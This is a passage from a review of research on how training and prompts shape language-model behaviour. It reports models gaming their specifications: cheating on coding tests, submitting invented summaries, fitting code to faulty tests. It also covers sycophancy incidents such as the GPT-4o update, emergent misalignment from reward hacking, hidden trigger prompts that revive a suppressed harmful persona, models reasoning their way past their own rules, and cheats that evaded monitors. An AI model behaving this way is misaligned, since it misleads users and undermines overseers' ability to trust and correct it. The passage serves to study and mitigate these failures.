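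Zahraei and colleagues reply that a disclosed correction serves both aims. The model can report that the article recommends putting infants to sleep on their stomachs, then add that this contradicts medical advice. The parent learns what is safe and that the article is unreliable. Silently reversing the advice might protect this infant, but it would leave the parent trusting the article and would mislead a fact-checker about what it said. Zahraei and colleagues limit their argument to requests to report a source, and think the model should intervene if a user asks whether to follow the advice.

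The reply is a persuasive argument against silent reversal, but FaithGap also counts much else as failure. Under its rules, a summary that reports the claim and then corrects it with "However" is unfaithful, although a separate note with the same content is acceptable. Writing "according to the document" counts as hedging, though many editors would insist on it. A one-sentence limit also leaves little room for a separate disclaimer.

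The FaithGap also counts refusals as unfaithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the final 70-billion-parameter Tülu model had almost the same FaithGap, 32.3 and 31.4 points. On sensitive topics, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the opposing documents and silently reversed 1.3%. A refusal is unhelpful, but the user knows that there is no summary. The rate of silent reversal is therefore more informative about surface compliance than the FaithGap.

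That rate may be much lower outside the experiment. Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Under the plain prompt, the models gave unfaithful summaries of about 41% of the posts, mostly by hedging. But across 4,592 responses, including those with step-by-step reasoning, only two silently reversed the post. The researchers think the posts' informal style explains the difference, because the claims in them were less forceful than those in the artificial studies.

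### Learning from examples in the prompt

Summarising tests whether a model will report a view it rejects. Sorensen and colleagues instead tested what they call in-context steerability, a model's ability to adapt to a pattern it could not have known in advance. For example, the prompt might contain one person's answers to several survey questions, and the model has to predict that person's next answer. General knowledge helps only a little, because people with different views answer the same questions differently.

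The team collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, ratings by individuals and draws from random distributions. A prompt describes the task and gives examples one by one. Before each new example, the team records the probability p that the model gives to the correct output. The loss is −log p, averaged over examples, so a model does badly if it is confident and wrong. For multiple-choice tasks, they also measure accuracy.

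The comparison covered base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The tuned model was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what tuned models train on. On tasks with free-text outputs, the tuned model had a higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and a lower one in 2. But on eight sets of ordinary questions with a single right answer, instruction tuning significantly raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and significantly lowered it in 2.

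The table shows Gemma 3 12B's results on a typical task, predicting individuals' answers in the World Values Survey. The last row is for the model trained with Spectrum Tuning, the team's own method.

| Version | Correct predictions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.1% | 1.50 |
| Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 1.36 |

The tuned model got nearly as many answers right as the base model, but its loss was far higher (4.10 compared with 1.50) because it was often almost certain of the wrong answer. A loss of 1.50 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 22%, and a loss of 4.10 to less than 2%.

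Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that instruction tuning creates expectations too strong for examples to override. The earlier odds calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a person's previous answers multiply the odds of "disagree" by nine. A base model that starts at even odds moves to a 90% probability of "disagree". A tuned model that starts at 99% for "agree" moves to only 8% for "disagree", even though its odds changed by the same factor. The team also suggests that models may have trained too much on tasks with one right answer, or too narrowly on particular benchmarks, and leaves all three possibilities for later work.

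### Which stage is responsible

These comparisons cannot separate the effects of SFT and preference training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers evidence from a related task, in which a model must produce random outputs with stated probabilities. The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual probabilities. In the OLMo 2 family, this error rose at every training stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. For a fair coin, an error of 0.442 would mean producing one side 94% of the time.

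SFT and DPO contributed about equally to that rise. Mistral 7B, whose developers describe it as tuned without RLHF, also had a much larger error than its base model. Dierking and colleagues cite another result that points to the supervised stage. Goyal and colleagues found that as instruction tuning proceeded, models at first relied more on information in the prompt that contradicted memorised facts, then less.

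*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended behaviours that Tülu 3 models had learned from parts of their SFT data. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these behaviours and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them. A rise at the DPO stage in one test therefore doesn't predict what DPO will do in another. The paper suggests examining which features the DPO comparisons reward and penalise.

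The choice of prompt can decide which model looks better. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions on school mathematics problems. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no examples, the base models consistently did better. The tuned versions matched or overtook them only when the prompt included worked examples. Sorensen and colleagues reduced the risk of underrating tuned models by trying three prompt formats on each one and reporting the best result.

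### Why base models need examples

Base models adapt well to examples because pretraining text is full of them. A model predicts a questionnaire, a price list or a collection of poems better if it uses the earlier entries as clues to the later ones. A bare command is a weaker clue because an answer may not follow it in ordinary text, as with the earlier question about the capital of France. Instruction tuning removes this ambiguity by training the model to always respond. It also tends to concentrate probability on a few good responses, which helps when there is one right answer but hurts when the examples call for something unusual.

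Sorensen and colleagues measured this trade-off on 22 tasks, each with many valid answers that a program can check. They drew 100 outputs for each task and counted the distinct valid ones. The table gives averages over the three model families.

| Prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
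| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Given only a description, base models produced valid outputs less than 20% of the time, compared with over 70% for tuned models. But the tuned models scored low because they repeated themselves. With three examples, the base models produced the right kind of output, and about twice as many different ones.

The better model for the coffee entrepreneur may therefore depend on how she explains what she wants. If she writes "be blunt", an instruction-tuned model is much more likely to give her a critique at all. If she pastes in several critiques from a mentor she trusts, a base model might adapt better to his standards. However, the team didn't test critiques of business plans, and a base model might imitate the mentor's phrases as readily as his judgement.

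### Training for steerability

Spectrum Tuning is a form of supervised training meant to teach a model to use both descriptions and examples. It uses the same kind of data as the team's tests. Each training text contains a task description followed by examples in random order, and only the outputs count towards the loss. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it learns to spread its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it learns to revise those probabilities based on the earlier examples.

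On tasks from sources left out of training, the method mostly raised steerability to the base model's level. In 15 multiple-choice comparisons, its accuracy matched the base model's in ten, exceeded it in three and fell below it in two. Its loss was lower in 14, so the method mainly improved how well the probabilities fitted the answers. On free-text tasks, the method and the base model usually tied.

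Standard Spectrum Tuning starts from the base model, so it avoids the loss of steerability rather than repairing it. The team also applied the method to models that were already instruction-tuned. On a scale where standard Spectrum Tuning scores 1.00, these models' average multiple-choice loss fell from 2.62 to 1.08, below the base models' 1.19. As with recognition training on cultural values, fairly light further training recovered most of what seemed lost.

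In a test with open-ended chat requests, the new models often failed to meet precise requirements, such as answering in five words. On general benchmarks, they performed about as well as their base models and worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models. Sorensen and colleagues think that giving the single best chat response and covering many valid ones may conflict so deeply that users will need a separate model for each.

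## Prompts used during training

A prompt normally affects only the conversation in which it appears. If it is also present during training, it can change what the model learns, and so how the model behaves later without it. Context distillation, for example, trains a prompt's effect into the weights. In 2025 two groups of researchers instead used prompts to limit how much of an unwanted trait models learned from their training data. They trained models on responses that showed the trait, and added an instruction asking for it to the training prompts. After training they removed the instruction, and the models showed the trait much less than models trained on the same responses without the instruction.

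This is called inoculation prompting. Suppose a developer's example critiques are good in most ways but too flattering. The developer could add "Flatter the user, however weak the plan" to every training request and leave the line out when the coffee entrepreneur uses the assistant. That would take far less work than rewriting the critiques.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

In the simplest demonstration, from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions, with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. On ordinary chat requests, the trained model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" on the Spanish examples and no system prompt on the French ones. When they tested this second model without a system prompt,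 it never replied in Spanish. When they inoculated the French examples instead, the model never replied in French.

The method also worked when the same answers showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. After training on answers in Spanish written in capitals, with the same instruction, the model replied in English and still often used capitals. But it used them less than it would have without the instruction, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why.

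Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on flaws that developers worry about more, in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. In one of their four settings, they trained a small base model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming problems whose solutions were all cheats. Each solution returned the value that the one visible test expected and would have failed on other inputs. The inoculation prompts asked for this kind of code. At test time, a solution counted as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think that it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheats.

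Using different prompts in training and testing doesn't alone explain the result. Wichers and colleagues also tried unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, and these worked much worse. Tan and colleagues found no benefit from a placebo that resembled a successful prompt but didn't mention the unwanted trait.

### Why the instruction helps

Both groups suggest that training changes a model less when it uses an inoculation prompt. Suppose a model starts its reply in Spanish 1% of the time under a neutral prompt and 98% of the time when told to speak Spanish. In training on a Spanish reply, the choice of language adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats, to the loss under the neutral prompt, but only about 0.02 nats with the instruction. Because the loss with the instruction is already so low, training does little to adjust the weights to make Spanish the default.

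Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula:

change in the trait without the instruction = k · (level in the training signal − level the instruction produces before training).

The number k measures how much of the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction. In a small test with eight traits, k was usually close to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the example critiques are flattering, the model starts out flattering 20% of the time, and k is 0.8. If an instruction raises flattery to 80% before training, it leaves a gap of ten points, so training raises the default rate by only eight points, to 28%. If the instruction has no effect, the gap is 70 points, and training raises the default rate to 76%.

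The formula predicts that the best inoculation prompts are those that bring out the trait most strongly before training. In four tests, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the trait and how well it worked as an inoculation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The coding experiment doesn't fit this pattern. The prompts worked even though none of them made the Qwen base model cheat before training, probably because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. Perhaps the model learned during training to connect the cheating with the instruction. If so, an instruction doesn't need to bring out the trait before training, and the formula leaves out part of the mechanism.

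Models that follow instructions may still refuse a prompt that asks for harmful behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to elicit the behaviour before training, possibly for that reason. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a villain.

The formula also applies to good traits, so an instruction that brings out both a wanted and an unwanted trait will suppress both. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on playful, empathetic replies and inoculated against playfulness, the model also learned little empathy. Inoculating against brevity when the replies were short and playful didn't suppress playfulness, presumably because short replies aren't especially playful.

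Small differences in wording can affect which behaviour the method suppresses. In another setting, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer to a mathematics problem was always right and the assistant praised and confirmed it. The model could therefore learn to confirm wrong answers too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise, a token-level sign of sycophancy, but the model still endorsed wrong answers, which was the goal-level failure. An assistant inoculated against flattering language might similarly tell the coffee entrepreneur, in a sober tone, that her forecast is sound.

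A developer also has to know before training what the unwanted trait is. Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggested that the protection may weaken as training goes on. Both papers studied only supervised fine-tuning.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, so an instruction to misbehave can produce more misbehaviour for the reward to reinforce. Anthropic still found the method useful there. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model in coding environments from the company's production training, where it learned to earn rewards by cheating. It then misbehaved in ways the training had not rewarded, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

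Ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts made this model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. The training had apparently corrected the model's default behaviour mainly in the kind of situation it covered. A developer who tested only in chat would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

Telling the model during the coding training that cheating was acceptable substantially reduced the emergent misalignment. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation that a model that learns to cheat against its users' wishes may come to predict that the assistant is malicious in general, whereas cheating with permission doesn't imply malice.

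Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a weaker version of the RLHF result with supervised training. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The resulting model almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them in the form of a Python string.

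Recontextualisation avoids inviting the misbehaviour. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues introduced the method in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). As *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes it, the model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on those answers under a prompt that permits it. For example, a developer could tell the model not to flatter while it writes critiques, then replace that instruction with permission to flatter before updating the weights. The model would be trained to give honest critiques even where flattery is allowed. According to Tan and colleagues, the method can reduce specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of its objective but misses the purpose.

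The evidence for inoculation in reinforcement learning is mixed. Africa and Holmes cite a later study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* that the result can also depend on chance.

They moved the inoculation to midtraining, a stage between pretraining and instruction training. They trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode, represented by a token new to the model. They then trained the model to give harmful advice under a system prompt indicating that mode, and tested it without one.

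With supervised training, the midtrained model gave harmful advice in 21% of test answers, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. Its misalignment rate on other tests was 17%, compared with 41%. The midtrained model still learned harmless features of the same data, such as replying in German. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced harmful advice more, and reduced misalignment on the other tests by about as much.

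In reinforcement learning that rewarded only harmful advice, a model without protection misbehaved almost all the time. O'Brien and colleagues repeated each run with different random seeds. With documents covering three kinds of misbehaviour, the misbehaviour rate stayed close to zero in every run when the system prompt did not mention the mode. With documents about only one kind, and with ordinary inoculation prompting, the misbehaviour spread beyond its intended context in at least one run. It also first appeared at widely different points in training. An average over such runs can look like moderate protection when some models are almost fully protected and others have very little protection.

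When the reward also covered precise formatting instructions, ordinary inoculation prompting did better than midtraining. The benefit of midtraining was inconsistent in a 30-billion-parameter model, and in the 120-billion-parameter model it shrank when the documents totaled well over 300 million tokens.

### Removed, or waiting for a trigger

If a model learns to show a trait only when instructed to, the trait is still in the weights. Africa and Holmes measured this in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on cheating solutions to programming problems. They used a variant of inoculation that adds examples without the unwanted trait. The table shows how often the model cheated on new problems.

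| Model | Prompt does not ask for cheating | Prompt asks for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without inoculation | 96% | 96% |
| Trained with an inoculation prompt in English | 5% | 76% |
| Trained with a new token, removed afterwards | 4% | 30% |

Before training, the model cheated on 32% of problems when the prompt asked it to. English inoculation therefore gave it a much better default but also made it much more likely to cheat when asked than before.

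Inoculation changes the model's default behaviour, but the model can still show the trait when asked. This could be ideal for encouragement, since the coffee entrepreneur would get a frank critique by default and a friend in low spirits could still ask for kindness. It is less desirable when the trait is harmful, because any user can ask for it.

A more serious problem is that the trait can return without a request. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that leads models to adopt the persona of a notorious dictator when a question has a certain format, and inoculated it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Without inoculation, the models claimed to be the dictator in 31% of test answers. Of ten inoculated models, seven did so in at most 1% of answers when there was no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%.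 Some of the models adopted the persona even when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

A second inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The risk of triggering the persona by accident therefore varies greatly with the inoculation prompt's wording, and testing without a system prompt would not have revealed the difference between the two prompts.

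The new token was meant to avoid such accidents, because its meaning came entirely from the midtraining documents. But when O'Brien and colleagues told their model in plain English that it was "in quarantine mode", without using the token, the rate of harmful advice rose from 21% to 51%, about the same as for a model with no inoculation. "Sandbox" and "simulation" had smaller effects. None of these words produced harmful advice before the harmful training, so the model was not simply treating them as requests for it.

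Africa and Holmes had more success with a token that they trained to represent the unwanted trait and deleted before testing (last row of the table). On tasks involving dangerous sports and financial advice, none of 21 prompts that a user could type made the trained model's answers much more dangerous than the original model's. Someone with access to the weights could still search for strange strings of text that brought back much of the behaviour in two of the three models. The method also failed against sycophancy, as the Qwen model confirmed wrong answers in 27% of cases under ordinary prompts, compared with 30% without inoculation and 18% with an English instruction.

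These experiments mostly used fixed training examples, and triggers may be weaker when a model learns from its own responses, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt later produced misaligned replies to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, related or opposite prompts produced no misaligned replies. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B, so developers can't rely on this approach.

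Dilution and later repair, the obvious alternatives to inoculation, can hide misbehaviour too. When Dubiński and colleagues diluted insecure code with ordinary chat, GPT-4o's answers looked aligned in standard tests even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they asked for a Python string, 25% of the answers were misaligned. Triggers are therefore a weak reason to prefer either alternative over inoculation, but a strong reason to test a model under prompts that resemble its training, including ones with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests a way to find triggers. The prompts that brought back most of the suppressed behaviour produced internal signals close to those produced by the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts did.

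### When later rewards oppose a trained character

Training can also use text that describes how a model should behave, such as a constitution. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether a character acquired this way persists when the model is rewarded for breaking its rules. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained it first on documents about a constitution, then on answers it had written with the constitution in its prompt, and finally by reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the rules. Three rules required the model to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. Two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, made it easy to measure how much of the character the model had learned.

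The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. In 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b went from giving harmful answers to 8% of new disguised requests to 82%. The character-trained models reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up after 120 steps. Continuing to reward them for following their constitution on some of the other prompts slowed this further, but the rate still reached 65%. The rule against harm doesn't seem to explain the delay, because a model whose constitution lacked that rule learned about as slowly.

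The character-trained models retained their rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they generated reasoning for why the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. Howe and Carroll saw similar motivated reasoning when the constitution was in the prompt. The character-trained models had the rules in their weights, and putting the constitution back into the prompt did not restore the refusals.

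A second experiment trained the models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Character training did not prevent them from learning to cheat on new coding tasks, and mixing in questions that rewarded following the constitution made no difference. Those questions were single exchanges, some about not gaming a metric, whereas the coding tasks took many steps. As with RLHF in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, good behaviour in conversation did not carry over to agentic work. Language-model monitors also caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's on one of two coding benchmarks.

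The models kept more of their trained character in behaviours other than the one being rewarded. After the coding training, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on short written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases. After the training on harmful requests, they lied barely more than before on an honesty test, while the original model lied more. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often weakened, even when following the constitution still earned rewards. The reason given in the constitution for its rules made little difference to these results.

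Khursheed and colleagues made the opposing rewards unusually strong. Half of the prompts in the first experiment used the mathematical disguise, and every coding environment in the second could be cheated. They also used only one 20-billion-parameter model and did a single training run for each version of the constitution. They suggest that rewarding adherence to the constitution might work better in agentic tasks, or with a larger share of the training, but they tested neither.

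## Evidence from deployed systems

Developers have sometimes explained in public why a released model misbehaved and how they tried to fix it. These accounts involve full-scale training and real users, which the experiments so far mostly lack. But they have no control group, and developers usually change several things at once and publish only part of what they know. The effect of prompts is especially hard to judge. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) note in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that developers rarely report systematic tests of how their system prompts affect a model's behaviour.

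### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

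OpenAI had not published either GPT-4o system prompt, but both leaked. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, found that the old one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe" and that the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had written that the model launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so the old phrase seemed to be the cause. OpenAI later confirmed that it wasn't, and other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The employee had apparently blamed the prompt for a problem in the model's weights.

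OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, from 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

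Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that flattering responses score one point lower than frank ones on the main reward, and that each of three changes shifts the total by 0.4 points in favour of flattery. With any one change, flattery still scores 0.6 points lower, and at β = 10 the formula for the optimum makes the odds of a flattering response over a frank one about 400 times lower than before training. With all three, flattery scores 0.2 points higher, and those odds are about seven times higher than before training. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

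OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not show that it was correct. It wrote only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Restoring the old weights undid all the changes at once, so the result suggests that the update caused the fault but doesn't show which part was responsible. To test the effect of the thumbs-up reward, OpenAI would have had to repeat the training with only that reward removed, and it reported no such run.

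### What the tests before release missed

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had generally looked good, and people had seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

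The A/B tests were a poor check on this change. They measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and the model then scores better on a test based on their ratings. Bai and colleagues had the same worry when they used one reward model to check another that had learned from the same raters. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer than the ratings but more independent of the reward.

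### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

OpenAI used both steering methods on the same fault within about a day, but it gave no measurements of the model with only the new prompt, which limits how well the two can be compared. It wrote that the prompt had mitigated "much of the negative impact", yet it still replaced the weights.

Three months later, OpenAI compared the two methods directly in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It wrote that system prompts are easy to change but have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than changes in post-training. For GPT-5 it therefore scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of realistic conversations, the average sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the reasoning version. In early A/B tests, the standard model's rate of sycophancy was 69% lower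 than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

These are large improvements, and the A/B figures come from real traffic. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI does not say whether the grader that measured the improvement was independent of the one that supplied the reward. If it wasn't, part of the gain may reflect flattery the grader did not detect.

A system prompt can also have a large effect. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, adopted racist personas and produced hate speech. According to Neumann and colleagues, xAI blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt. If that is right, a few lines of text drastically changed the behaviour of a trained model. The formula for the optimum allows for both limited and drastic effects, since a prompt's effect depends on how strongly the trained reward opposes the prompted behaviour.

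### A reward for one prompt that changed the others

OpenAI traced a more trivial fault in much more detail. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

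The Nerdy prompt contained no instruction to mention goblins. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a special reward to encourage the personality, and an audit compared the reward's scores for different responses to the same problem. In 76.2% of the datasets, responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher. This is a simple case of a mis-specified reward, because responses earned separate points for a feature that happened to accompany playfulness.

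OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions of the creatures increased under that prompt during training, they increased without it by nearly the same proportion. The habit evidently spread to other prompts because the model uses the same weights for all of them. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then made the habit worse, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. It found many creature words in the supervised data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did.

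OpenAI again used a prompt as a stopgap and training as the remedy. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, never to mention goblins, pigeons or several other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* points out that the instruction appears twice in the prompt.

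Goblin metaphors are harmless and easy to count. If OpenAI had instead offered a "Supportive" personality and rewarded it for reassurance, the coffee entrepreneur might have received a gentler assessment of her forecast without choosing that personality. Searching for a particular word would not have revealed the change.

### Habits that depend on the wording of a question

*Chunky Post-Training*, a paper written partly by researchers at Anthropic, presents SURF, a tool that searches systematically for unintended habits in models. SURF starts from a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model writes hundreds of prompts with various combinations of features, and another scores the tested model's responses from 0 to 100 for how badly they fail. Features of the prompts that produced the worst failures then appear more often in the next round. After several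 rounds, the tool keeps the 75 worst cases.

For unwarranted contradiction, 52% of these cases were clear failures for Claude Haiku 4.5, 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These results come from a deliberate search for failures, so ordinary users would see far fewer. But when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled each version 100 times, the failure rates in most tests were still in the tens of percent, so the failures were not just accidents of the original wording.

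When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 would reply that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Researchers tried dozens of versions of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku said no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A person would read these as the same question. Haiku could plainly do the addition, so its training had not taught it to look past the wording to what the user wanted to know.

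Nobody outside Anthropic can trace this habit to its source, because the training data are private. The researchers did trace similar habits in Tülu 3, whose data are public. Its supervised data included about 250 questions with false premises, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane, paired with answers that rejected the premise. The trained model also rejected true premises in questions of the same form, denying, for example, that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. To test the cause, the researchers trained models on different data mixtures. Removing the false-premise questions made this error less common, and so did adding questions with true premises. The models still rejected over 90% of the false premises.

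A prompt's format could matter as much as its phrasing. Tülu 3 had been trained on data-extraction tasks with a particular layout that called for answers like "YES" or "No". Putting 1,500 logic questions in the same layout, without asking for short answers, shortened Tülu 3's responses by 70% on average and reduced its accuracy by 14%. The change hardly affected another model, Qwen2-7B.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude models, which describe the intended behaviour at length. With these prompts in place, SURF found fewer failures, and those it found were harder to reproduce. The content of the instructions may not fully explain the improvement. In a separate test on Tülu 3, putting almost any example conversation before the invention question made the model less likely to reject a true premise, even when the examples showed the mistaken behaviour. The training questions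 had nothing before them, so any added text may have made the input look less like those questions. A fair test of Anthropic's prompts would compare them with irrelevant text of the same length.

The traced causes are all in supervised data, so they are not evidence against learning from human preferences. However, the later stages of training generally did not remove the habits.

### Telling a model not to game its score

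A model rewarded for passing automatic checks may learn to pass them in unintended ways, and may keep doing so after release even when the user forbids it.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes tests in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to summarise a set of articles, but one of the files is empty. The model games the specification if it submits an invented summary without mentioning the missing article. Every frontier model in the study, all from 2025, gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often.

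To find out where the behaviour comes from, the team compared four open models with versions given further training in reasoning, mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Gaming increased after this training in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. Averaged over the pairs, the rate roughly quadrupled in coding tasks and rose by 43% in the others. Since much of the training was in mathematics and coding, this pattern suggests that rewards for task scores were responsible.

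The comparison is imperfect because the models differed in other ways. One pair also differed by a round of DPO, and some of the models had trained with reward models on a broader set of tasks. The earlier versions were also less capable, and in some settings they made too little progress to have any chance of gaming, so part of the increase may come from greater skill rather than a greater tendency to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) has a similar ambiguity, since it found that stronger models generally cheat more on coding tasks that no honest solution can pass.

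Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment substantially reduced gaming, as did letting the model give up, but neither eliminated it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied the strength of the instructions given to five models playing three puzzle games. All five cheated less under strict wording than under ordinary wording, and less again when the prompt forbade cheating outright, but the rate did not reach zero. Raising the stakes in the prompt had little effect, though it made Claude and Gemini cheat slightly less, which the researchers had not expected.

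Some tests of this kind leave it unclear what the user wants. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models had to write a function to a specification, and the prompt said that the task would be accepted once all five tests passed. One test contradicted the specification, so no function could satisfy both. A model that fitted its code to the faulty test might have been cheating, or might have decided that the user cared about passing. A follow-up with seven models removed the ambiguity by adding a one-sentence instruction to give the specification priority, leave the faulty test failing and explain the conflict. Passing all five tests is clearly disobedience only when the prompt includes an instruction like this.

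Gaming can make a model's abilities almost impossible to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, but it did not report rates for different wordings.

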